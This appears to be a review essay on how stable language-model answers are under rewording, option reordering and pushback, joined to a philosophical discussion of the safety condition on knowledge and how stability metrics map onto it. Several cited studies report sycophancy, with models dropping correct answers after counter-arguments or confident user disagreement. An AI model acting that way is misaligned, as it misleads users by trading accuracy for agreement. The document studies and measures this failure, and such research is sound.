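Factual and opinion answers are about equally stable when words are replaced with synonyms, but their stability differs by 16 points when the answer options are reordered. Testing only synonyms would miss this gap. Llama and Mistral, for example, were very stable on several factual tests but much less stable when the order of options in opinion questions changed.

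The option-order figure for opinion questions may be too low. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer when they reordered the options, but opinion questions don't have one. If they compared the options' letters instead of their content, a model that chose "agree" every time would appear to change its answer. The 13-point gap for layout doesn't have this problem. Still, four model families are too few to show how well one kind of stability predicts another.

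### Correct answers that meet a counter-argument

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep a correct answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. They had each model write arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options of 2,052 MMLU questions. In a new session, the model answered each question, and if it was right, it saw one of those arguments and answered again. The prompt didn't mention that anyone disagreed. In a second version, the researchers told the model that it had written the argument earlier.

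| Model | Correct answers given up | With the argument labelled as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B's stability differed greatly between two tests. In Hanna and Feng's test of option order, it kept the same choice in every rotation for about 45% of MMLU questions. In the test here, it changed 97% of its correct answers after reading a counter-argument. Even allowing for the different samples of questions, most of the correct answers that stay the same under reordering must change when the model reads a counter-argument.

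The rate also varied by subject, from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes, averaged over all seven models. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that mathematics has answers a model can verify, while wrong answers in the humanities are easier to argue for plausibly. They switched reasoning off in every model, so the results may not apply to models that can work through an argument before they reply.

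Knowing more facts doesn't guarantee more resistance either. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, with up to three of the copies instructed to push the same false answer. After each round, the researchers questioned the other copies privately. On one set of 40 questions, Tencent's HY3-preview and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the facts beforehand. With three copies pushing the false answer, HY3-preview ended up giving it for 25% of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B for 80%.

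Huang and colleagues call this an existence result because they tested only six models. It shows that two equally knowledgeable models can differ greatly in resistance, but not how common such differences are. They didn't reword the questions, so HY3-preview's knowledge may also have been more stable from the start.

A model can drop a correct answer even when nobody disputes it. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked 16 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true. They then put before the question 100 statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. Models stopped accepting up to 36% of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, had a smaller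 effect.

### Does stability before a challenge predict resistance to it?

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) required a model to answer both a question and a rewording of it correctly before they tried to talk it out of the answer. They contradicted the model, asserted a specific false answer, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority. Eight small models adopted the false answer in 52 to 96% of cases.

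Staying correct under one rewording is not enough to make an answer reliable in other ways. It may still help, but we can't tell from the study, because it has no comparison group of answers that were correct in only one of the two wordings.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, used a stricter filter but did not reword the questions. They took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer when other speakers in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis. Across the 995 questions, misleading context cut accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

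They then tried to predict which answers would hold. For each fact, they also asked about eight or so related facts, and scored the model by its success rate on the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related ones. The main answers in this comparison were all perfectly consistent, so only the related facts could separate them. When other speakers gave misleading information, these were the drops in accuracy for the top and bottom 35% of facts:

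| Model | Top 35% | Bottom 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3 | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| OLMo2 | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

Testing related facts therefore gives some information that repeating the question does not. A perturbation set doesn't give it either, because all its variants are about the same fact. The drops are also much smaller than the 66-point drop in the first test, so how well an answer withstands misleading context depends heavily on what that context is.

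The strongest evidence that stability matters comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. In the main test, the model read 240 short moral scenarios and judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Huang and Zhang collected 21 answers to each scenario, then replayed one of them followed by a message from a user who was fairly confident of the opposite verdict. They also ran each replay without the user's opinion, and subtracted the rate at which the model changed its verdict in those runs from the rate in the runs with the opinion.

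The opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on scenarios where at least 4 of the 21 answers had gone the other way than on scenarios where all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points in the first group and 17.5 in the second. But scenarios with full agreement were so common that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models this opinion moved most. Variation before the challenge is therefore a good warning sign, but finding none is only limited reassurance. These results come from moral judgments and repeated runs, so they may not hold for factual questions or rewordings.

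Nikeghbal and colleagues found that first answers that later changed tended to be longer and contain more hedging, so these traits may be signs of weakness.

### Corrections and capitulations

When a user disputes a wrong answer, the model should change it. A single flip rate counts this correction the same as giving up a right answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score.

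Huang and Zhang separated the two cases with arithmetic problems. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

Whether the models showed their working may explain this. Sonnet showed numerical working in 15% of its replies without pushback, but in 70 to 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and it usually reached the right answer when it did. Most of Haiku's changes came in replies with no visible working.

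The kind of pushback also changes which model looks weakest. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models on the moral scenarios, once by their response to users who stated the opposite opinion and once by their response to users who only disputed the answer. The two rankings were almost unrelated (an average correlation of −0.01). GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points when users stated the opposite opinion and 5 when they mildly disputed its answer, while Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22 points respectively.

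The wording of the pushback also matters. When Dutta and colleagues phrased a single challenge 12 ways, Qwen 3.5 4B's rate of false answers ranged from 22 points below the rate for their standard wording to 8 points above it, though on only 36 questions. A test of resistance to pressure therefore needs its own set of reworded challenges.

A false answer also doesn't mean that the model has lost the fact. After Llama 3.2 3B adopted a false answer, it gave the right one in 8% of cases when asked again in the same conversation and in 89% when asked in a new one. The wording of the question also differed between the two. A smaller comparison kept the final question the same, and the model was right in 16 of 46 cases after the full conversation and in 42 of 46 after a neutral one.

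Dutta and colleagues also tested stability as a safeguard. Whenever a model reversed its answer, they asked it the original question and a rewording in two new conversations, and accepted the result only if the two answers agreed. Across two models, this reduced lasting false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But the new conversations left out the user's correction, so a stable answer could be out of date. In a separate test where the correction was right, the safeguard reduced correct final answers from 163 in 200 to none.

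### Stable answers that are wrong

A model can hold on to a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, sorted answers by whether they were right at first and whether the model kept them under pushback such as "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." These are the results for 100 TruthfulQA questions in six languages:

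| Model | Right, kept | Right, changed | Wrong, kept | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 23.4% | 11.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.8% | 22.9% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5% | 16.5% | 8.3% | 14.7% |

Llama changed 65% of its answers and Qwen 50%, but each abandoned a correct answer in about 23% of trials. The difference between their flip rates comes almost entirely from answers that were initially wrong. Pokharel and Agrawal call the last column "uninformed deference" and treat it as a failure. That seems too harsh, because the user was right to object in those cases and some of the new answers may have been correct.

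Answers that the models kept after pushback were more likely to be right than their first answers overall. For Llama, 69% of the kept answers were right, compared with 48% of all first answers. The figures were 81% and 64% for Qwen, and 88% and 77% for GPT-5.4 mini. Between 12% and 31% of the kept answers were still wrong, depending on the model.

Giving the same answer when the options are reordered can be much weaker evidence of correctness. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, LLaVA was right 46% of the time when it made the same choice in every order, about the same as its average accuracy of 47% on all the questions, so stability didn't help predict correctness for this model. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that, among larger language models, more consistent models tend to be more accurate, but this comparison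 between models doesn't establish that any particular stable answer is right.

Common misconceptions are one likely source of stable errors. If a false claim appears in the training text in many phrasings, a model can learn it just as it learns a fact, and rewording the question won't expose the error.

Methods for detecting what a model doesn't know might catch such errors, but their results can also change when the prompt does. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) examined six of these methods on small and medium-sized open models. One method asks the model how confident it is. The researchers applied it to Llama-3.1-8B before and after shuffling the answer options. Of the questions this method flagged as unknown at least once, it flagged only 20% both times.

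Different methods also gave conflicting results. In the worst case, two methods agreed on only 7% of questions for the same model, so one must have accepted nearly every question that the other rejected. Much of that disagreement probably comes from differences in how strict the methods are.

A detector's decisions can also stay stable when the model's answers change. For Mistral-7B, adding a worked example to the prompt hardly affected which questions a detector based on token probabilities accepted. But the model gave the same answer with and without the example to only 68% of the questions accepted both times.

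### Memorised test items

Some answers may be stable because the model saw the test questions and their answers during training. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, suggest this might explain an odd result. They edited either a question or the model's written reasoning, and graded each edit from 0 (should not change the answer) to 3 (should change it).

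Editing the question usually had a larger effect on the answer than editing the model's reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B was an exception on a set of sports questions. The strongest edits to its reasoning changed its answer 96 percentage points more often than the weakest did, but the difference was only 12.6 points for edits to the question. Le and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the original questions and answers, but they didn't test this. A model that tends to give the same answer whatever the question could produce a similar result.

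Rewording can also be used to test for memorisation. A model that has memorised an answer should keep it both when a rewording preserves the question's meaning and when an edit makes a different answer correct, whereas a model that understands the question should change its answer in the second case. Models sometimes overlook small edits to unfamiliar questions too, so the tester would need to make the same edits to equally difficult new questions that the model can't have seen. If the old answer persists more often on the public questions than on the new ones, memorisation is the likelier explanation.

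Comparing two copies of a model, one trained with the test questions and one without, would give stronger evidence. Le and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Golchin and Surdeanu. A model that had seen the test items in training preferred the original wording of an answer option to rewordings of it, while a model that had not seen them showed no such preference.

That result also shows that memorisation can affect stability in either direction. A model that has memorised the exact text of a question may answer incorrectly when the question is reworded, which makes its score look fragile. A model that has learned to connect the question's general topic with the answer may give that answer in every wording. A comparison of the two copies should measure all-correct accuracy as well as headline accuracy. If exposure raises only headline accuracy, rewording reveals the memorised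 answers, but if it raises both by the same amount, rewording alone can't detect them.

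## What does the safety condition on knowledge require?

Under the safety condition, someone who knows a truth could not easily have been wrong about it. In 1948, Bertrand Russell described a true belief that fails this test. A woman sees a clock that reads twelve and concludes that it is noon. It is noon, and she has good reason to trust the clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If she had looked five minutes sooner, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

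Her belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes one from around 770 by the Indian philosopher Dharmottara. In it, thirsty travellers walk towards a mirage and happen to find real water under a rock at that spot.

Safety is one proposal for what these beliefs lack. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it and been wrong. An older proposal, sensitivity, requires instead that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false. Safety is usually proposed as one requirement among others, so a safe true belief may still not be knowledge.

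### Three versions

Ernest Sosa's 1999 version requires that if a person S believed a claim P, P would be true. For Sosa, this means P must be true not only in the actual situation but also in the other close situations where S believes it. On the standard theory of such "if" statements, the actual situation is the closest to itself, so the statement is true whenever S believes P and P is true. Every true belief would then be safe, including the one about the stopped clock. Williamson points out in *Modal Epistemology and the Logic of Counterfactuals* that Sosa rejects this part of the theory.

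Timothy Williamson's 2000 version of the safety condition is that a person who knows something "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Suppose someone looks at a tree and believes it is exactly 400 inches tall, which happens to be right. They would have believed the same of a tree 401 inches tall, because nobody's eyesight is that precise. They could easily have been wrong, so they don't know the height to the inch.

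Duncan Pritchard's version of the safety condition requires a belief to remain true in all very close situations, and in most nearby ones, where the person forms it in the same way as they actually did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* takes this version from papers published between 2007 and 2009.

All three versions of the safety condition rule out knowledge in the stopped-clock case. They differ in how much error they allow, which errors count, and whether anyone can apply the condition without first judging who has knowledge.

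### What makes a case near?

A *nearby case*, which philosophers often call a close possible world, is a situation similar enough to the actual one that error in it counts against knowledge. Overall resemblance is a poor guide to closeness. *Knowledge Under Threat* (Bogardus, 2012) uses the example of President Nixon and the nuclear button. A world after a nuclear war looks nothing like ours. But if Nixon had pressed the button in the last days of his presidency, there would have been a war, so a very different world was only one action away.

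Nearby cases can also differ from the actual one in their past or their future. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Sally sees red shoes in a showroom with red lighting. If the owner could easily have put white shoes there instead, Sally doesn't know that the shoes are red, because white ones would have looked the same. That nearby case has a different past, in which the owner put out white shoes. If nearby cases always shared our past, many true beliefs about the past would be safe automatically, however bad the person's memory was.

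The safety condition also has to cover nearby times. At exactly noon, the claim that it is noon can't be false. To explain why the woman with the stopped clock doesn't know the time, the condition has to include what she would have believed if she had looked a little earlier or later.

Closeness has no agreed definition. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions* summarises a talk in which the philosopher John Hawthorne went through several candidates. If a case is close when it has a noticeable objective chance of happening, true beliefs about the past are automatically safe, because the past can no longer turn out differently. Another candidate defines closeness by ordinary danger. A woman might believe that a lion can't hurt her and be right only because, unknown to her, it is glued to the floor. She is in no danger, but her belief still seems too lucky to be knowledge.

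Dutant (2010) suggests in *Two Notions Of Safety* that safety needs two notions of closeness. Most epistemologists have relied on only one, which concerns what could in fact have happened in the specific circumstances.

### The same basis

The *basis* of a belief is the method or grounds a person uses to form it. Suppose a grandmother sees her grandson looking healthy and concludes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was fine. Comesaña explains in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases* that Robert Nozick used this example to show that sensitivity must take the basis into account, and that similar examples led Sosa to do the same for safety. Even if the grandson could easily have been ill, the grandmother's false belief would have been based on the family's word, so it doesn't count against what she learned by looking at him.

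Deciding how broadly to describe a basis is difficult, and philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Suppose someone looks at a pencil on a desk, then walks backwards until it is only a blur. If the basis is "looking at the pencil", it includes the mistakes they would make from far away. They would then count as not knowing that the pencil is there, even when standing next to it.

A very narrow description causes the opposite problem. If the basis of the woman's belief is "looking at a clock that reads twelve at exactly noon", she can never go wrong on that basis, so her belief counts as safe even though the clock has stopped. Excluding that description seems reasonable, but it is hard to state a general rule that does so and still allows descriptions we need, such as "looking at a pencil from close up".

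Philosophers also disagree about whether people must be able to tell the bases of their own beliefs apart. Nozick thought so, but Williamson and Pritchard do not. Suppose you infer that two people are married because each is wearing a wedding ring. One always wears the ring, while the other often leaves it at home. Williamson counts these as different bases, even if the two rings look like equally good evidence to you. Whether a belief is safe can therefore depend on facts that the believer cannot check.

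In some of Williamson's formulations, P must be true in every close case where the person believes it on a *similar* basis, not just the same one. The condition then depends on two judgements of similarity, one about situations and one about bases.

### Missing beliefs and neighbouring claims

Only nearby cases with a false belief count against safety, so a belief can be safe even if the person could easily have failed to form it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone sees a car on the road and believes that it is approaching. They might easily have looked at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car. They would then have missed a truth, but they would not have believed anything false.

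Safety therefore depends partly on whether a person who loses a true belief ends up with no belief or a false one. If the false belief is about something else, it also depends on which claims count. Sosa's formula covers only P, so errors about other claims don't count. Pritchard counts other false beliefs that the person would form in the same way, and some of Williamson's formulations also cover neighbouring claims.

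Here is how the two approaches treat some variations on the example of the car. Assume that each could very easily have happened.

| What happens in the nearby case | Only P counts | Neighbouring claims count too |
|---|---|---|
| The person watches a squirrel and forms no belief | Harmless | Harmless |
| The person mistakes a van for a car, and no car is coming | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The person mistakes the car for a van | Harmless | Unsafe |
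| The person isn't looking, and a friend falsely says that a car is coming | Harmless | Harmless |

In the third row, the person falsely believes that a van is approaching. In the last row, the person falsely believes that a car is coming, but on a different basis.

The Barn County example helps explain why neighbouring claims might matter. Henry drives through an area full of barn façades that look exactly like real barns from the road. By luck, he looks at the only real barn and thinks, "That is a barn." He could easily have looked at a façade and thought the same, but that thought would have been about a different object. The real barn could not easily have been a façade, so his actual claim is true in every nearby case. If only that claim counts, his belief is safe, even though many philosophers would say that he doesn't know. Counting his possible mistakes about the façades as well makes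 his belief unsafe, which fits their judgement.

Similarly, if the clock had stopped ten minutes earlier, the woman would have looked at it at noon and believed that it was ten to twelve. That belief would have been false, but it differs from her actual belief that it was noon. Counting neighbouring claims also stops a lucky guess at a sum from qualifying as safe just because the correct answer could never have been false.

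There has to be a limit on which neighbouring claims count, however. Everyone sometimes misjudges what they see, and one mistake about a distant bird shouldn't stop a person from knowing that there is a car in front of them. Williamson's most detailed formulation considers only claims close to P, believed on bases close to the actual one. That seems sensible, but it doesn't specify how close a claim has to be.

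### How much error does safety tolerate?

Pritchard's tolerance for some errors comes from a theory of luck. If a sniper's bullet misses someone by inches, they are luckier than if it had missed by several feet, because a smaller change would have made it hit them. Similarly, a true belief is luckier if a smaller change would have made it false.

*In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) applies this theory to two people with losing tickets in a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Lottie concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. Luttie reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Intuitively, Luttie knows that she has lost and Lottie doesn't, even though a misprint in the newspaper is more likely than a winning ticket. Knowledge must therefore depend on more than a low probability of error.

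Pritchard allows no errors in the very closest cases, because a condition that required a belief to be true only in most nearby cases would let Lottie's belief pass. Her ticket loses in almost all of them. Lottie's belief fails the stricter condition because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Luttie would have been wrong only if someone at the newspaper had entered the wrong numbers and several editors had missed the mistake.

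Pritchard thinks it is too strict to allow no errors in any nearby case. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute that has never failed, and a few minutes later believes that the bag is in the basement. He seems to know this, even if the bag gets stuck in a few nearby cases. But if the chute had a defect on which every bag nearly catches, a case in which he is wrong would be very close to the actual one, and he would no longer seem to know.

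These verdicts are plausible, but the explanation depends on treating a lottery win as a very close possibility and a misprint as a more remote one. Pritchard gives good reasons for that ordering but no general way to measure how close a possibility is.

Williamson allows no false beliefs in any close case. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) argues that safety is not a matter of probability, partly from how people ordinarily use the word "safe". If you are safe from being shot by X, by Y and by anyone else, you are safe from being shot. That inference would fail if "safe" meant only "at low risk", because small risks add up. With 100 independent risks of 1% each, the chance that at least one happens is 63%.

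The risk of error can add up across beliefs in the same way. Suppose a person has 100 true beliefs and there are 100 nearby cases, none of them very close. Each belief is false in exactly one case, a different one for each belief. Pritchard's version counts every belief as safe, since each is true in 99 of the 100 cases. But if the person combines them into one long claim, that claim is false in all 100 cases. On Williamson's version, a belief formed by combining safe beliefs is also safe, provided the person holds it because of those beliefs.

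A safety condition that allows no error also has a problem, because almost any belief about the future has some tiny chance of being false. If every such possibility counted as close, we would know almost nothing about the future. Williamson avoids this result by denying that every possibility with some chance of happening is close. His answer is consistent, but it makes the condition depend even more on what "close" means.

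### Why Williamson's version is not a recipe

Williamson does not define closeness independently of knowledge. To decide whether a possible error is similar enough to matter, we may already have to judge whether the person knows. Safety therefore doesn't give us a method for working out who knows what, and Williamson warns that anyone who tried to use a general understanding of it that way "would very likely get it wrong".

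Suppose that Henry is on foot and the nearest façade is too far away for him to reach. Someone who thinks he knows that he is looking at a barn will say that the possible mistake is too remote to count, while someone who disagrees will say that it is close enough. Williamson's condition is compatible with both views, so it can't settle the disagreement.

Bogardus points out that this also protects Williamson's version from counterexamples. A counterexample would be a case where someone knows something but could easily have been wrong in a similar case. But once we agree that the person knows, we will conclude that the case of error wasn't similar enough. Bogardus therefore tries to refute only versions of the safety condition that don't define similarity in terms of knowledge.

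A condition like this can still be informative. In the talk that 3:16 AM summarises, Hawthorne suggests treating safety as a model like those in economics, which simplify their subject to show its structure. Williamson's condition explains why someone can know that a tree is tall without knowing its height to the inch. To give that explanation, we can start from cases where we already agree about who has knowledge.

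Pritchard wants a condition that doesn't depend on prior judgements about knowledge. Such a condition is easier to test, but someone still has to decide which cases are near and what the basis of the belief is. In 2007, Sosa stopped treating safety as a requirement for knowledge and turned to a theory based on a person's abilities. The test in that theory is whether an ability could easily have produced a false belief under normal conditions. Comesaña interprets Sosa as accepting that we can't specify those conditions without referring to knowledge, which would bring Sosa's later view closer to Williamson's.

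## Which parts of the safety condition can a stability score measure?

A stability score can measure whether a model gives false answers to close variants of a question it has answered correctly. The safety condition also covers cases in which the fact itself would have been different. The score leaves these out because every variant of a question has the same correct answer.

Researchers developed these metrics to study robustness, not safety. Any correspondence between the metrics and the safety condition is an inference from the philosophers' definitions and the published formulas.

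### From believers to models

| Safety condition | Stability test |
|---|---|
| A person | A model |
| A belief | The model's answer |
| Having no belief on the matter | Declining to answer |
| A nearby case | A variant of the question |
| The basis of the belief | The model with its settings, tools and prompt format |

Treating an answer as a belief is a working assumption, and it is weakest for multiple-choice tests. A model forced to pick an option may be guessing, and we wouldn't normally say that a person believes their own guess. A changed answer is better evidence of an unsafe belief when the model could have declined to answer.

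The last row requires the most decisions because the basis can be described broadly, as "asking Qwen-3 8B", or narrowly, as "asking Qwen-3 8B in English, with reasoning on and random sampling off".

Whether a model uses long reasoning can change its score a great deal. In the July 2026 tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-3 8B answered 31.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in every wording without long reasoning, and 61.5% with it. The first figure covers 382 questions and the second covers 262. Someone who always uses the model with reasoning on has little reason to care about its errors with reasoning off, so it makes sense to treat the two modes as separate bases and report both scores.

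If the basis includes the exact prompt and random sampling is off, the model gives the same answer every time, so every correct answer would be safe by definition. Defining the basis this narrowly is the same mistake as in the stopped-clock case. But if the basis covers every prompt anyone might write, including prompts designed to mislead, hardly any answer would be safe.

A reasonable compromise is to keep fixed whatever the user would keep fixed and vary what could easily have been different. A bank's help service might give its model the same instructions every day, while customers word their questions differently. The tester should then vary the wording and leave the instructions alone. If the service uses random sampling, repeated runs of the same wording are also nearby cases.

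### Which false answers count?

Sosa's version of safety fits these tests poorly because it counts only errors about the original claim P. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when first asked for Australia's capital, and "Sydney" when the question is reworded. P is the claim that Canberra is the capital, which is true however the question is worded. The second answer is false, but it is a belief in a different claim, so it does not count as an error under Sosa's version. The first answer would count as safe even if every rewording led to "Sydney".

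Stability tests can be relevant only to versions of the safety condition that also count errors about neighbouring claims. Williamson's most detailed formulation suits these tests well because it covers claims close to P, the claim believed. If P is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", then "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a close claim, and a reworded prompt is a close case.

As with the lucky guess at a sum, the correct answer to every question in a perturbation set is the same in all variants, so the model can go wrong only by giving a different answer.

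Some answers are neither true nor clearly false. If a model names a city that doesn't exist, for example, it is debatable whether it has made a claim at all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawthorne thinks such cases should count against knowledge, as failed attempts at a true belief. That supports the ordinary practice of marking an invented name wrong.

### Matching metrics to formulations

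| Metric | Closest idea in philosophy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| All-correct accuracy | Williamson: no false belief in any close case | Treats a refusal as a failure |
| Threshold on θ, with no errors on the closest variants | Pritchard: no error in very close cases, few in other nearby ones | Requires a ranking of variants by closeness |
| Mean accuracy over many items | General reliability of a method | Doesn't identify which answers are safe |
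| Any-correct accuracy | Whether the fact is stored at all | Allows errors in all variants but one |

A threshold alone is not enough to measure Pritchard's version. Suppose two questions each have ten variants, five light rewordings and five translations, and the model gets nine of the ten right on each. Its error on the first question is in Portuguese, and its error on the second comes when "Which city" changes to "What city". All-correct accuracy fails both questions, and a threshold of θ ≥ 0.9 passes both. Pritchard's version would pass the first and fail the second, assuming that the light rewordings are very close cases and the translations are not.

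Giving closer variants more weight in an average would not fully solve this, because correct answers on enough distant variants could offset an error on a close one. A better rule would allow no wrong answers on the closest variants and wrong answers on at most a small share of the others.

Someone still has to decide which variants are closest. The number of changed words is a poor guide, since a short phrase can make a prompt very strange. It seems better to rank variants by how likely the user was to choose that wording instead. The bank could estimate this from a log of its customers' questions, and it should fix the ranking before seeing the model's answers.

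Mean accuracy over a benchmark corresponds to a different requirement, *global reliability*, which is a method's record across many claims. The encyclopedia distinguishes this from *local reliability*, the method's record on one particular claim. For knowledge, Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske require only local reliability, Colin McGinn requires only global reliability, and Alvin Goldman requires both.

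Mean accuracy measures global reliability. The per-item success rate θ falls between global and local reliability, because it covers a single question but counts every wrong answer the model gives to that question.

A good θ may not be enough, as an example from the encyclopedia shows. Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card says that oranges are fruits, and the second that America is a province of Australia. Rewording the first card would reveal nothing wrong, because Pat would believe the new sentence too, and it would also be true. We can see that the method is bad only by looking at the other cards.

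### Refusals are not errors

Suppose a model gets five wordings of a question, answers three correctly and declines the other two:

correct, correct, declined, correct, declined.

This item fails all-correct accuracy, and its θ is only 0.6, because the model sometimes declined to answer. But the model never gave a false answer, and declining does not violate the safety condition. All-correct accuracy is therefore stricter than safety.

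A corrected score can count wrong answers only. If w is the number of variants of an item that the model answers wrongly, then

error-free accuracy = Σ [x₀ = 1 and w = 0] / N,

where, as before, N is the number of items and x₀ = 1 means that the model got the original wording right. The formula requires this because safety is a condition on a true belief that someone actually has. The item above gets full credit. Error-free accuracy is never lower than all-correct accuracy and never higher than headline accuracy.

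For a version of the safety condition that tolerates some errors, the tester can use the *error rate when answering*, w/(c + w), where c is the number of variants answered correctly and w is the number answered wrongly. This can be much higher than the share of all variants answered wrongly. If a model answers one variant correctly, answers one wrongly and declines 18, it is wrong on 5% of all variants but on 50% of those it answers. The 50% figure better matches Pritchard's version, which covers only nearby cases where the person still forms a belief.

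Refusals reduce the evidence that an answer is safe. In the example, three correct answers rule out only error rates above 63%, while five would rule out those above 45%.

The correction could matter a lot on SimpleQA. These are the results that Faghih and colleagues report, with the first three columns covering the original wording:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | All-correct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
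| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 50.0% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 24.4% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 79.9% | 4.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 36.5% | 54.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 3.2% | 95.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.4% | 2.5% | 97.1% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always answered and was usually wrong. GPT-4o still looks less dependable if we count only the questions each model got right in every wording, although it got more right than GPT-4.1-mini in the original wording.

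Error-free accuracy might reverse the order of the two models. It must lie between 7.6% and 19.8% for GPT-4o, and between 8.4% and 15.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. Narrowing those ranges would require the grades for each wording of each question.

Many of the correct answers GPT-4o lost may have turned into refusals, since it declined more of the reworded questions than of the originals. But the published totals show only net changes, so some right answers may instead have become wrong while a larger number of wrong answers became refusals.

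A model could score well on error-free accuracy by answering the original wording and declining every other wording. Its answers would count as safe, but they would be of little use to anyone who phrased the question differently. Testers should therefore publish both the score and the share of variants the model answered. For example, Qwen-2.5 7B declined nearly everything, and when it did answer a question in its original wording, it was wrong about six times out of seven.

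### Is one correct answer enough?

Any-correct accuracy counts a question as correct if the model answers it correctly at least once, even if its other answers are wrong. Faghih and colleagues defend it for open questions, arguing that a lucky guess is very unlikely.

A guesser might know more than that argument allows for. A model that associates Australia with Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra, but hasn't learned which is the capital, would be guessing among only three cities. If it guessed afresh for each of nine wordings, it would be right at least once 97% of the time, but six or more times only about 4% of the time. Requiring most of the answers to be correct would therefore be a much better test of whether the model has stored the fact, and would still allow some errors.

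*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the any-correct rule to diagnose why small models acting as agents did worse when their instructions used other names for household objects. To find out whether the models understood the names, the researchers put 111 names into five kinds of prompt, including a direct question and a sentence to complete. They counted a name as a persistent failure only if the model was wrong in all five.

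Models with at least 7 billion parameters had few persistent failures, so the researchers concluded that missing knowledge could not explain the agents' poorer performance. This is a sensible use of the rule, though a lenient one, because the models only had to recognise the right object in a list. Random guessing would avoid a persistent failure 41% of the time with ten objects in the list and 10% of the time with 50.

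Janeiro and colleagues make the fullest case for scoring each answer option by its best wording. Their method, ParaEval, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to write five alternative wordings of each option in a multiple-choice question, leaving the question unchanged. ParaEval then scores each option by the wording to which the tested model gives the highest probability, and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. They chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model "knows the fact in any form". An average, they argue, would measure robustness instead.

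To test the method, they trained pairs of models from scratch on the same documents, one in English and one in a Spanish translation. Since the two had read the same material, Janeiro and colleagues reasoned that a difference in their scores must come from the test. These are some of the results, including HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible way to continue a passage:

| Test and model size | English, usual scoring | Spanish, usual scoring | English, ParaEval | Spanish, ParaEval |
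|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 33.5% | 30.9% | 34.4% | 33.9% |
| MMLU, 8B | 41.2% | 37.8% | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 46.9% | 45.1% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| HellaSwag, 8B | 54.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 51.1% |

ParaEval reduced the gap to about half a point or less on all four multiple-choice tests and at all three model sizes. A comparison within English gave similar results on one test. A model trained on text translated into Spanish and back scored 2.3 points lower than the standard model on easy science questions, but only 0.1 points lower under ParaEval. On HellaSwag, the retranslated model went from 4.4 points behind to 1.3 points ahead under ParaEval.

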